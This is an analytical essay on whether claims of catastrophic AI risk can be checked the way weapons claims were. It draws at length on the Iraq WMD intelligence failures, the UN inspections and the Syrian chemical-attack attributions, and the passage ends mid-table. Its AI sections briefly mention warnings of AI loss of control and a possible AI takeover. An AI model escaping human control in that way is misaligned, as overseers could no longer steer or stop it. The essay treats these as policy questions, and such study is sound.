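# Whether claims of catastrophic AI risk can be checked as weapons claims were

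## What a weapons claim asserts and what an AI risk claim asserts

A catastrophic-risk claim states that a technology could cause mass death, or harm that society could not reverse. Governments have made such claims about each other's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons for decades. Researchers, companies and governments now make them about artificial intelligence. In both fields, the people making the claim often hold evidence that outsiders cannot see, and a government that believes them may take drastic steps. But the two kinds of claim assert different things, so different evidence would confirm or refute them.

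In October 2002, five months before a US-led coalition invaded Iraq, the American intelligence agencies gave their joint view of Iraq's weapons in a National Intelligence Estimate, which the WMD Commission, a presidential panel, later summarized in its *Case Study* of Iraq. The agencies held that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program and could build a bomb by the end of the decade, that it had biological weapons and mobile plants for making them, and that it probably had up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. The dispute was over whether these weapons and programs existed. Nobody doubted what such weapons do, and Iraq had used chemical weapons before.

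Everyone agrees that AI systems exist, and anyone with a browser can try one. People disagree about what these systems can do, what someone could do with their help, and how more capable future systems would behave.

The case for a war over weapons can also include predictions about behavior, as it did with Iraq. In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, the political scientist Kaufmann (2004) lists four arguments that the Bush administration made for the war. It argued that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons, that he was close to having a nuclear one, that he was cooperating with al-Qaeda, and that almost nothing could deter him from killing Americans. A search of the country could settle whether the weapons were there, but not whether Hussein would have risked American retaliation by using them, and after the invasion removed him from power, nobody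 could observe what he would have done. Kaufmann therefore argued from Hussein's record, reviewing the decisions between 1974 and 1993 that the analyst Kenneth Pollack had cited as signs of recklessness. This part of the Iraq debate most resembles the debate about AI, because it depended on a prediction about behavior in circumstances that never arose.

### Error, slant and the evidence for each

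Ground truth is the fact that people can ultimately check a claim against. For Iraq, it was whether the stockpiles existed, and the Iraq Survey Group, which searched after the invasion, found no substantial ones. Outcome evidence comes from later events or discoveries and shows whether a claim was true. For example, most US agencies had thought Iraq wanted a set of high-strength aluminum tubes for uranium centrifuges, but the Survey Group concluded that the tubes were for rockets.

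Process evidence is the record of how people made a claim, such as drafts, dissents, internal estimates and testimony. The WMD Commission found a lot of it. For example, nearly all the information about the mobile biological plants came from one fabricator, code-named Curveball. Intelligence officials had serious doubts about him before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case to the UN Security Council, but nobody told Powell about those doubts.

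Politicization means shaping an assessment, or how it is presented to the public, to serve a policy or interest rather than the evidence. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee 2026) describes an example from Baghdad in March 2005, when a general sat down at a young CIA analyst's laptop and deleted a graph of rising attacks an hour before he was due to speak to the president. Politicization can also occur without pressure from above. In SMU's interview *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, the political scientist includes cases where analysts slant their findings to suit their own views. This matters for AI because many of the people assessing the danger work for the companies that build the systems or have argued one side of the question for years.

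Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater or more certain than the evidence supports. Kaufmann offers four marks by which to recognize it, any one of which is enough:

- claims beyond the range that disinterested experts would find plausible;
- a run of worst-case assertions on matters that have little to do with each other;
- a double standard that favors alarming intelligence over reassuring intelligence;
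- circular reasoning, as when officials cited Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had the weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

The last three concern the form of an argument, so a reader can look for them before anyone knows whether the claim is true. The first requires disinterested experts who roughly agree on what is plausible, and AI currently has no such group.

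A claim can be false without being slanted. In its covering letter to President Bush, the WMD Commission (2005) called the intelligence agencies "dead wrong" on almost every prewar judgment about Iraq's weapons, yet concluded that the analysts had told the president what they believed. In the commissioners' account, the analysts began with a reasonable guess, based on Iraq's history of using and hiding weapons, and came to treat it as a presumption. When Iraq explained that the tubes were for rockets, analysts took the explanation for a cover story. The result was "a theory that almost could not be disproved". *On the Politicization of Intelligence* (Tomes 2015) separates such habits of mind, which are largely unconscious, from politicization, because they have different origins and call for different remedies. A claim can also be slanted and happen to be true, and only evidence about how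 the assessment was made would reveal the slant.

Officials can also slant a claim after the analysts have finished. Crail reports in *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* that the Senate Intelligence Committee tested for this in 2008. Its staff compared five major speeches and other statements by senior officials with hundreds of prewar intelligence documents. They described the postwar findings but did not base their conclusions on them, so the method would have worked just as well if nobody had searched Iraq. Many general statements about Iraq's weapons matched the intelligence of the time, though officials had expressed some of them with more certainty than the analysts had. Specific claims had less support. The committee found no intelligence to support the statement that Iraq ran underground weapons facilities beyond the reach of conventional airstrikes, and it found that the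 available intelligence contradicted suggestions that Hussein was prepared to give weapons to terrorists. Four Republican members objected that the majority had refused to examine similar statements from the Clinton years and had given the officials no chance to respond.

Much of the argument over whether the Iraq intelligence was politicized arises because some writers are judging the analysts' work and others are judging how officials presented it. The WMD Commission found no evidence of political pressure on the analysts, but it did not address whether senior officials had hyped the results, as Time's *No Holds Barred* noted. Slate complained that the commissioners relied on a CIA official's narrow definition of politicization, "alteration of analytical judgments under pressure to reach a particular conclusion". The Carnegie Endowment (2005) pointed to a passage deep in the commission's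 own report that needs explaining even under that definition. It describes two CIA analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves" after they questioned Curveball. Kaufmann denies that the errors came from mistakes by the agencies at all, which is hard to reconcile with an Estimate that was itself wrong on nearly every count. Most likely, the analysts erred and the officials then overstated what the analysts had given them.

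### Five kinds of AI claim, by how someone could check them

Claims about AI vary widely in how directly they can be checked against the facts. The easiest to check are claims about what a present model can do. For example, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports a finding by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) in the spring of 2026, solved 71.4 percent of the expert-level problems in a set of hacking exercises. The finding comes from a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do, usually run before or soon after release. Anyone with the model and the exercises can repeat it. Its external validity, the degree to which the result holds outside the conditions of the test, is still an open question. AISI also runs models against "cyber ranges", simulated company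 networks, but acknowledges in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that these lack the active defenders and defensive tools of a well-protected real network. A high score therefore shows that a model has a skill but leaves some doubt about how much damage the model could do with it.

A second kind of claim concerns uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI model than with other resources. One such claim is that a novice with a frontier model would get further toward making a dangerous pathogen than a novice with only the internet. The model's test score alone proves little, because a novice may get the right answer from the model and still spoil the experiment. The natural check is a trial that randomly assigns people to work with or without the model and compares their results. Letting participants make the pathogen would be unethical, so researchers use a safe,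 related task as a proxy test. They must then argue that success at the safe task predicts success at the dangerous one.

Claims about the speed of AI development can be checked by waiting. AISI tracks a "time horizon" for cyberattack skills, which is roughly the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models then surpassed the projections. The revision raised the implied yearly growth from a factor of about 2.8 to about 5.9. Outcome evidence arrived within months and showed that the horizon was growing faster than first estimated. It cannot show how long the trend will last, or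 at what point on the curve a catastrophe becomes possible.

Claims about how a future system would behave are harder to check. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said that he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (reported in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably predict, steer or stop an AI system. Researchers can look for warning signs in today's models, but the claim is about models that do not exist yet, under conditions nobody has set up. If developers heed the warning and hold back, those conditions may never arise. People disagree about whether this makes such warnings unfalsifiable.

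Estimates of the probability of extinction are the hardest to check. That same month Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). If one forecaster gives extinction within ten years a 10 percent chance and another gives it 1 percent, the first thinks survival 90 percent likely and the second thinks it 99 percent likely. Survival would therefore favor the second forecaster by a ratio of only 99 to 90, and an observer who began with no preference between them would end up about 52 percent confident in the lower figure. If extinction did happen, nobody would be left to check the forecasts. People can test weather forecasts by counting whether it rains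 on a tenth of the days given a 10 percent chance, but there is no series of extinctions to count. Outsiders can instead examine the reasoning behind the number, including any nearer-term predictions that follow from it.

### Checking compliance and checking danger

Proposals for international agreements on AI would require another kind of checking, which is easy to confuse with those above. If governments agreed to forbid training runs (the long computations that produce a model) above a certain size, inspectors would need to establish whether a large run had taken place. In *Nuclear arms control verification and lessons for AI treaties* (2023), Baker argues that this may be no harder than tasks nuclear inspectors have managed, provided that governments concentrate on things they can verify, such as specialized chips, and prepare the methods in advance. Hatz's survey of the field, *The Nuclear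 Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), covers this argument as well as work by Sastry and colleagues, who favor controlling chips for similar reasons but note limits to the comparison with uranium. Chips give off no radiation, so they are harder to detect, and once somebody has released a trained model's weights (the numbers that make it work), others can use the model without repeating the training.

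Even perfect verification of this sort would show only whether a country had kept to the limit, not whether a run above the limit would harm anyone. For example, almost the only thing the agencies got right about Iraq was that it had deployed missiles with ranges beyond the limit set by the United Nations. That violation was real, but it did not show whether Iraq had chemical or biological agents to put in the warheads. This seldom causes trouble in nuclear arms control, because people agree that the banned weapons are dangerous, whereas they disagree about the danger of AI. A working inspection system for AI could therefore lead people to put more trust in a threat assessment that the inspections had not tested.

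### Where the comparison comes from

A sizable literature already compares AI with nuclear technology. Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for works that explicitly draw on nuclear history or theory to make recommendations about AI, and found 43. They fall into four areas: the early development of transformative technologies, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. These works discuss verification constantly, but nearly always as a way to check compliance with agreements. They say much less about how to test the threat claims that motivate those agreements.

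Critics distrust the analogy for several reasons. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military device, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Software is intangible and hard to monitor, private companies lead its development, and it changes faster than institutions can respond. Several of the works also stress that governments lack a consensus on the risks of AI like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945. This last difference matters most for checking claims, because the bombing showed, without expert assessment, that an atomic bomb could destroy a city.

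Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even if AI and nuclear weapons are not closely similar. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows which approaches have failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. A policy that worked for uranium but would fail for software is still instructive because of that difference. This is a fair defense of studying the two together, but it doesn't support any specific AI warning. A reader who hears AI likened to the bomb may also assume that AI's effects are as certain as the bomb's.

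Buck Shlegeris's *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* (2025) is mainly about how a shock changes politics. He argues that before the attacks of September 11, 2001, the officials who wanted to remove Saddam Hussein were one faction among several. The attacks had no real connection to Iraq, but they fitted that faction's general view of the world and made it dominant. An AI disaster well short of extinction might likewise empower people with a prior agenda, including those most worried about an AI takeover, and they might choose bad policies or carry them out badly. Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, says he is no expert on the war and had consulted one national security professional, so the essay is better read as a hypothesis than as a historical finding.

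He suggests that the agencies may have been overcorrecting for having underestimated Iraq's weapons programs before the 1991 Gulf War. The WMD Commission's account supports him. In November 1990 analysts judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, and the discovery that it had been much closer influenced their assessments for years. He also thinks that people outside the administration deferred to it too readily because much of its evidence was classified. Outsiders must similarly decide how far to trust AI companies when they describe the abilities of models they have not released.

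## How the claims about Iraq's weapons were checked before and after the 2003 war

UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. A historian at the National Security Archive reviewed declassified documents and concluded that American intelligence agencies learned very little new about Iraq's weapons in those years (Prados, 2008, *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*). He writes that Iraq's foreign minister, whom the CIA had recruited as a source, and several Iraqi scientists denied that the weapons existed, while exiles who wanted Hussein overthrown insisted that they did. The agencies largely discounted the denials.

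### What officials claimed and what the public could see

Vice President Dick Cheney made the broadest claim on August 26, 2002, when he told a group of veterans in Nashville that there was "no doubt" Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and was amassing them for use against America and its allies (RFE/RL, 2002). In October the CIA published a white paper on Iraq's weapons that looked like a summary of the classified Estimate. The Carnegie Endowment later compared the two and found that the white paper made the agencies seem more confident and more united than they were.

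Powell (2003), in *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council*, gave the most detailed public case on February 5 and assured the Council that he had "solid sources" for every statement. He based part of his case for hidden stockpiles on anthrax that Iraq had not accounted for. Iraq had admitted to making 8,500 liters, UN inspectors in the 1990s had estimated that it could have made 25,000, and Iraq had not proved that it had destroyed any.

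The rest was mostly inference from what Iraq seemed to be hiding. One satellite photograph showed 15 bunkers at a munitions depot at Taji. Powell said four of them held chemical weapons, citing a special security post and a decontamination truck nearby. A later photograph showed the truck gone and UN inspectors arriving. The inspectors found nothing in the bunkers, and Powell suspected someone had tipped off the Iraqis. He admitted that he found such images hard to read himself, so he was asking the Council to trust the specialists who had read them for him.

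Powell also played recordings of Iraqi officers. In one, from January 30, headquarters told an officer in the field to clear out the scrap areas and abandoned areas and make sure that nothing forbidden was there. Powell took this as an order to hide weapons. But ten days earlier Iraq had promised the inspectors that it would look for leftover warheads, and an honest search might have begun with a similar order. The officer was also told to destroy the message, which is harder to explain innocently.

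President Bush had raised the mobile laboratories a week earlier in his State of the Union address, attributing the information to three Iraqi defectors (White House, 2003). According to a United Nations summary, Powell told the Security Council that the United States had first-hand descriptions of at least seven mobile factories on wheels and rails. He showed drawings of them because nobody had a photograph. Nearly all of this information came from Curveball, the fabricator whom the WMD Commission later described.

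The dispute over the aluminum tubes was about their purpose. National Security Adviser Condoleezza Rice said on CNN in September 2002 that they were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". The Senate Democratic Caucus' *Senate Intelligence Committee Report Confirms Bush Administration Spun the Truth* (2008) compares her statement with the dissents in the October Estimate. The Department of Energy thought the tubes were probably not for a nuclear program, and the State Department's intelligence bureau did not believe that Iraq had restarted one. The Caucus' page is partisan, but it quotes both the officials and the committee at length.

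Bush said the British government had learned that Hussein recently sought "significant quantities of uranium from Africa". The CIA handled this claim inconsistently. As Prados recounts, the agency had it removed from a speech Bush gave in October 2002 and objected when the British published it. Yet senior CIA officials repeated it to Congress at about the same time, and the agency did little to resist its use in the State of the Union address.

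### What the inspectors found before the invasion

Two UN bodies checked these claims through inspections in Iraq. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), under Mohamed ElBaradei, looked for a nuclear program. Between November 27, 2002 and March 18, 2003, UNMOVIC made 731 inspections at 411 sites and the IAEA made 237 at 148 sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. Inspectors had visited most of these sites in the 1990s, but 88 of UNMOVIC's and 27 of the IAEA's were new.

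The UNMOVIC teams came without notice. Blix (2003) reported in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* that Iraq had almost always let them in promptly, and that he had seen no convincing evidence that it knew in advance where they were going. The teams recorded the function and contents of every building at the old sites, tagged and sealed equipment, and used ground-penetrating radar to look for buried structures. They also took more than 300 chemical and biological samples. By mid-February they had screened three-quarters of these, and the results were consistent with what Iraq had declared. The IAEA sampled air, water, soil and vegetation, and drove vehicles with radiation detectors about 2,000 kilometers in three weeks.

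Interviews went worse, because many Iraqi scientists refused to talk unless an official was present or they could tape the conversation. UNMOVIC obtained only 14 of the 54 private interviews it requested. Iraq eventually named people who had taken part in destroying its anthrax, but the inspectors had to leave before questioning them.

UNMOVIC found no chemical or biological weapons in usable form. It found a few empty chemical warheads, which Iraq should have declared, and 231 illegal missile engines. It also established that the Al Samoud 2, a missile Iraq had declared, could fly farther than the 150 kilometers the Security Council allowed, and it supervised the destruction of 72 of these missiles. The inspectors could therefore detect a violation and get Iraq to correct it, at least when Iraq had declared the item.

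The inspectors had much more trouble checking items known only from documents. One Iraqi document suggested that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. Blix warned the Council that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", though he did not rule it out. A quantity is unaccounted for when a country made, or could have made, more than it can prove it used or destroyed. Iraq said it had destroyed its stocks in 1991, with no inspectors watching, but it could produce few records of this. It now offered to measure what it had poured into the ground, but UNMOVIC's experts doubted that anyone could work out the quantities so many years later.

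Inspectors confirmed part of Iraq's account. Iraq said it had destroyed 157 bombs built to carry biological agents, and digging at the site had accounted for 128 of them by the time the inspectors left. But the digging could not establish how much agent Iraq had produced. In his last briefing, in June 2003, Blix acknowledged that the inspections had not shortened the long list of unaccounted-for items, according to the United Nations summary, *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003).

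Much of the quarrel between Blix and Washington came from the wording of Security Council Resolution 1441, which had sent the inspectors back. The resolution required Iraq to hand over its weapons or prove that it had none. Powell therefore argued that the inspectors were not detectives and that Iraq's failure to provide proof was itself a breach. Blix agreed that Iraq had to provide the proof. But a government with bad records and no weapons would also fail this test, so Iraq's failure was weak evidence that it had weapons.

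Blix also questioned one of Powell's satellite examples, the supposed decontamination trucks at a munitions depot. The depot was a declared site that Iraq would have expected UNMOVIC to visit, and the two photographs were taken several weeks apart. He told the Council that the movement of munitions there could just as easily have been routine.

On March 7 ElBaradei presented the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* to the Council. To check the uranium claim, his inspectors had examined documents that supposedly recorded a sale by Niger to Iraq between 1999 and 2001. They compared the documents' form, contents and signatures with those of genuine letters from Niger's government and concluded, with the agreement of outside experts, that the documents were "not authentic".

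The claim that Iraq's aluminum tubes were for centrifuges took longer to check. American officials thought that Iraq had ordered the tubes to a finer precision than rockets needed. The IAEA collected Iraqi design documents, purchase records, committee minutes and samples, interviewed the people involved, and assembled a team of centrifuge experts. It found that Iraqi engineers had set the original dimensions before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets. Their copies worked badly, and successive committees changed the specifications. ElBaradei concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, and that Iraq was highly unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them in one. He added that three months of intrusive inspections had produced "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons program.

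Powell answered at the same meeting that Iraq had sought tubes in a European country that were 50 percent more exact than rocket casings required, according to PBS NewsHour's *Blix, ElBaradei Deliver Mixed Report on Iraqi Disarmament* (2003). The IAEA had just explained why Iraq would want tubes more exact than rockets needed. Blix told the Council that his teams had found no evidence of mobile biological plants and no underground facilities for chemical or biological weapons (United Nations, 2003), but Powell (2003) spoke that day of underground facilities "that we know exist".

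Kerr's *Coalition Forces Still Searching For WMD in Iraq* describes the reaction over the next ten days. Powell acknowledged on television that the Niger documents might be false. Cheney dismissed the IAEA, arguing that it had "consistently underestimated or missed" what Hussein was doing. He had a point about the years before 1991, when the agency missed most of Iraq's nuclear program, but a poor record of detecting secret programs is no reason to doubt its conclusion that the documents were forged.

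Blix had asked for months more of inspections, and France, Russia, China and Germany supported him. The inspectors left on March 18 and the invasion began the next day. By then the IAEA had refuted the Niger documents and made the centrifuge claim very doubtful. Inspectors had found no mobile laboratories, but this was weaker evidence because such laboratories could be moved. It was still unclear whether Iraq had kept stockpiles. Crail cites people familiar with the Senate's later inquiry who said that neither the intelligence agencies nor the administration reassessed the October Estimate, which rested entirely on information from before the inspectors returned.

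### The search after the invasion

Once the coalition controlled Iraq, it could search without asking permission. From June 2003 the Iraq Survey Group carried out the search, led first by the former UN inspector David Kay and then, from early 2004, by Charles Duelfer. It had between 1,300 and 1,400 American, British and Australian members, whereas UNMOVIC had kept only about 100 inspectors in the country. The Survey Group could also read captured government files and question detained officials, eventually including Hussein. It worked until about the end of 2004, by which time looters had stripped many of the sites and the growing insurgency had made travel dangerous.

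The coalition left the UN inspectors out of its search for weapons. Blix's commission reported that it had learned of the coalition's findings only from the media, and that nobody had asked it for information or help.

Even with full access, people could misread what they found. In the spring of 2003 coalition forces seized two truck trailers fitted with tanks and pipes. In May the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency judged them to be mobile plants for making biological agents, and Bush told a Polish interviewer that the weapons had been found. Blix told the Council in June that the trailers did not match the legitimate vehicles in the pictures Iraq had given him, but that he could not evaluate them from published material alone. The Survey Group later examined the trailers and concluded that they were almost certainly built to produce hydrogen, which the Iraqi army used in weather balloons.

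Kay told the Senate in January 2004 that "we were almost all wrong". Duelfer's report, published that autumn, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons program in 1991 and destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile the same year, with no credible sign that it had resumed production. Iraq also appeared to have destroyed its biological stocks around that time and to have given up the biological program by the mid-1990s. The searchers found some chemical munitions from before the 1991 war. They found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. So most of what Blix had listed as unaccounted for no longer existed, much as Iraq had said.

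Duelfer was less certain about what Hussein had intended. He judged that Hussein wanted to escape UN sanctions and then rebuild his ability to make such weapons, mainly out of fear of Iran. But the Survey Group found no written plan for this and relied heavily on what Hussein's subordinates understood him to want. Defenders of the war emphasized this finding, which may be right but was an interpretation of Hussein's wishes. In a 2005 addendum, the group said an official transfer of weapons to Syria was unlikely, but it could not rule out that someone had moved limited materials there unofficially.

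### What the inquiries found about pressure and exaggeration

Five official inquiries examined parts of the question of why so many people had said Iraq had weapons stockpiles when it did not. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported on the agencies' work in July 2004 and on officials' public statements in June 2008. The WMD Commission reported between those dates. In Britain, a committee under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reviewed the intelligence in 2004. The Iraq Inquiry under Sir John Chilcot, a retired senior official, published its much longer study of the war in 2016. Both British inquiries examined the dossier on Iraq's weapons that Tony Blair's government had published in September 2002.

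| Inquiry | Were the analysts pressed? | Did public statements go beyond the intelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee, 2004 | Found no evidence that officials pressed analysts to change their judgments about Iraq's weapons | Left this for a second phase |
| Butler, 2004 | Found no evidence of deliberate distortion | The dossier went to the outer limits of the intelligence and left out warnings about its weaknesses |
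| WMD Commission, 2005 | Found no evidence of political pressure | Did not examine this |
| Senate committee, 2008 | Gave no view on motives | Many weapons claims matched the intelligence; claims of an al-Qaeda partnership did not |
| Chilcot, 2016 | Found no evidence that Blair's office improperly influenced the dossier's text | The government presented the threat with a certainty that the intelligence did not justify |

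The inquiries agree more than the political argument about them suggests. None found that officials had ordered analysts to change a judgment about the weapons, and those that looked at public statements found that some were exaggerated. The 2004 Senate committee concluded that the main judgments in the agencies' own Estimate either "overstated" the evidence or lacked support in the underlying intelligence, according to NNBW's *Senate report condemns Iraq prewar intelligence*. An official who quoted the Estimate accurately would therefore still have overstated the evidence.

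The uranium claim shows that part of a claim can survive a refutation. Butler judged Bush's sentence about Africa "well-founded" sixteen months after the IAEA found that the Niger documents were forgeries. The British said they had other intelligence, about a visit by Iraqi officials to Niger in 1999. Iraq had already told ElBaradei about that trip and suggested it was the innocent origin of the reports. The remaining dispute was over the purpose of the visit, and Duelfer's searchers found no evidence that the officials had gone there to seek uranium.

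Paul Pillar, a former senior intelligence officer, was not surprised that the WMD Commission had found no politicization. Prados quotes his two reasons: analysts are reluctant to admit that they bent their own work, and successful politicization is nearly always subtle. Vice President Cheney visited CIA headquarters almost a dozen times and repeatedly sent his briefers back for more, even after they had checked and returned with the same answer. Prados argues that analysts learned what was welcome and censored themselves. This is plausible but hard to refute, because an analyst who censored himself would write the same report as one who sincerely agreed with Cheney.

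Prados has better evidence in the drafts of the CIA's white paper. A draft existed in July 2002, but Congress did not insist on an Estimate until September, so the white paper cannot have begun as a summary of the Estimate. Prados compared the July draft with the published text and found that every change added a charge against Iraq or sharpened an existing one, often in line with comments from the Pentagon's policy office. The British dossier also grew more alarming between drafts. These comparisons are strong evidence that officials shaped the public papers as advocacy. They are weaker evidence about whether the analysts privately doubted that Iraq had weapons, and Prados accepts that the agencies were overcompensating for their earlier underestimates.

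Pressure on analysts was much easier to see on the question of whether Iraq had links to al-Qaeda, because the CIA disagreed with the administration about it. The Pentagon's policy office produced its own assessment of the alleged links, and in 2007 the Defense Department's inspector general called this "inappropriate", though neither illegal nor unauthorized. Rockefeller (2008) went further in *Prewar Iraq Intelligence*, a speech he gave as the Senate committee's Democratic chairman, and said that officials had pressed analysts to support such links. Analysts and officials mostly agreed about the weapons, so there were fewer cases for an inquiry to find in which analysts had refused to support a claim.

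### Comparing public statements with the intelligence of the time

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Whether Public Statements Regarding Iraq by U.S. Government Officials Were Substantiated* (2008) checked speeches by Bush, Cheney and Powell against finished intelligence reports. This tested whether the intelligence supported a statement, so a true statement could fail, and a false one could pass if the agencies had made the same mistake. The inquiry did not try to establish what officials privately believed, and Rockefeller stressed that where a statement lacked support, the committee made no judgment about why.

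Bush's assertion in September 2002 that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons passed the check because it largely matched what the intelligence agencies believed. The Los Angeles Times' *Verdict mixed on Iraq claims* quotes a congressional official as saying that the nuclear claims "were substantiated" but "didn't convey the disagreements within the intelligence community." For example, Cheney said he knew "with absolute certainty" that Iraq was buying equipment to enrich uranium, and gave no indication that the Department of Energy's experts doubted it.

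The committee found less support for the statements about al-Qaeda. The intelligence supported statements that Iraq and al-Qaeda had been in contact, but the committee found that it did not support the impression officials had left of a working partnership. Cheney had repeatedly cited a supposed meeting in Prague between an Iraqi intelligence officer and Mohamed Atta, one of the September 11 hijackers, which the agencies had not confirmed. The committee also faulted the forecasts about the occupation. Cheney had predicted that Iraqis would greet American troops as liberators, but the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency had warned of serious resistance nearly a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate war report rebukes Bush, Cheney*.

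Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the committee, explained that many analysts suspected Iraq had underground weapons plants, but no agency claimed to know where they were or was even certain that they existed. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had nevertheless described them to Congress as facilities "we do know".

The committee approved the report 10 to 5, with two Republicans, Chuck Hagel and Olympia Snowe, joining the Democrats. Christopher Bond, the senior Republican, and three colleagues called the exercise a waste of time and accused the majority of cherry-picking. Besides the complaints about Clinton-era statements and about officials not having had a chance to reply, they pointed out that Rockefeller, Hillary Clinton and other Democrats had described the Iraqi threat in similar language. Rockefeller replied that members of Congress had no daily intelligence briefings and had received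 the Estimate only three days before the expected vote on the war.

The Democrats' own statements are good evidence that belief in the weapons was sincere and widespread, but they do not affect whether Rumsfeld had grounds for what he said about underground plants. The complaint about the right to reply is stronger, because the staff compared speeches with finished reports, and an official might have been relying on a raw report or an oral briefing that the staff never saw. Rockefeller also weakened his case on the day of publication by saying that the administration had led the country into war "under false pretenses", a judgment about motive that his committee had declined to make.

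The method also treats the intelligence as a fixed standard, a weakness the minority did not press. If officials had influenced the analysts, as Prados believes, that influence would itself make the officials' statements match the intelligence. Crail points out that the committee also left the UN inspectors out of the comparison. An official who repeated the claim about the tubes in mid-March 2003 could therefore be counted as supported by the October Estimate, even though ElBaradei had told the Security Council a week earlier that the tubes were probably for rockets.

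## Chemical weapons accusations in Syria and Southeast Asia

The question of Iraq's stockpiles was answered within two years because an occupying army could search anywhere in the country. Accusers seldom have such access. In Syria, investigators spent eleven years gathering evidence about chemical attacks while the accused government was still in power, and they found some of its hidden weapons only after rebels overthrew it. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using poison in Laos and Cambodia, and people still disagree about whether any such attacks took place.

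### Ghouta and a mission that could not name a culprit

On August 21, 2013, rockets filled with a nerve agent struck Eastern Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus, reportedly killing more than 1,000 people (UN News, 2025). Nine days later, the US government published a four-page assessment that blamed the Syrian government with "high confidence". The assessment cited satellite detections of rocket launches from government territory and intercepted communications, but the US government released neither. President Bashar al-Assad's government denied involvement and blamed the rebels (L'Orient Today, *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials*, 2026).

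A UN team led by the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström was already in Damascus to investigate earlier allegations, and it reached the first of the affected suburbs five days after the attack. The timing mattered because the nerve agent sarin breaks down quickly, though it leaves traces for some weeks in the blood of people who have breathed it and as breakdown products in soil. Laboratories found such traces in most of the blood samples the team took from survivors, and sarin or its breakdown products in many of the samples from the impact sites. The team reported "clear and convincing evidence" that surface-to-surface rockets had delivered sarin. It also warned that people had been moving munitions before and during its visits.

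Sellström's team did not say who had fired the rockets, because its mandate covered only whether anyone had used chemical weapons. It published the compass bearings from which two of the rockets seemed to have come. Human Rights Watch plotted these bearings on a map and found that they crossed at a Republican Guard base more than nine kilometers away. The weapons analysts Richard Lloyd and Theodore Postol then calculated that the larger type of rocket could fly only about two kilometers, and Sellström agreed that this was a fair guess. The crossing lines were therefore poor evidence, though many people had treated them as decisive. The mistake did not clear the Syrian government, but it gave people who doubted the accusation a real error to cite.

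To avert American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and agreed to give up its arsenal under a plan that the United States and Russia had negotiated. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, oversaw the removal of 1,308 metric tons of chemical agents, according to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination*. The deal did not require Syria to admit to the attack. Syria declared what it owned and amended the declaration 20 times, but the OPCW never accepted it as complete.

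### How investigators came to attribute attacks

In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's agreement, created a Joint Investigative Mechanism of the UN and the OPCW to identify those responsible for chemical attacks. Over the next two years the mechanism blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. It blamed the Islamic State group for two attacks with sulfur mustard.

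Investigators of the Khan Shaykhun attack could compare the sarin they found with Syria's own DF, the main ingredient of its sarin, because the OPCW had kept samples of the stock Syria surrendered in 2014. Laboratories found that sarin from the crater contained impurities characteristic of Syria's DF. Samples from several attacks also contained hexamine, a stabilizer that the Syrian program used in its sarin. Hexamine has ordinary uses, including in explosives and camping fuel, so its presence alone would prove little. It was harder to explain how rebels could have made sarin with the same full set of impurities.

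Russia objected that the investigators had not visited the crater and had relied on samples that passed through rebel hands. The investigators had judged the area too dangerous to visit, and they had compared those samples with others supplied by the Syrian government. Russia vetoed the mechanism's renewal in October 2017 and twice more in November, so its mandate ended. A government could thus stop an international body from naming culprits without showing that its findings were wrong.

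The OPCW's member states voted in June 2018 to let the organization identify who was responsible for chemical attacks. Until then it could say only whether an attack had taken place, according to AFP's *Western powers seek condemnation of Syria over sarin attacks* (2020). Russia and Syria argued that the decision went beyond the convention and usurped the powers of the Security Council. The new Investigation and Identification Team has published five reports.

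| Published | Place and date of attack | Agent | Whom the team held responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, March 2017 | Sarin and chlorine | Syrian air force |
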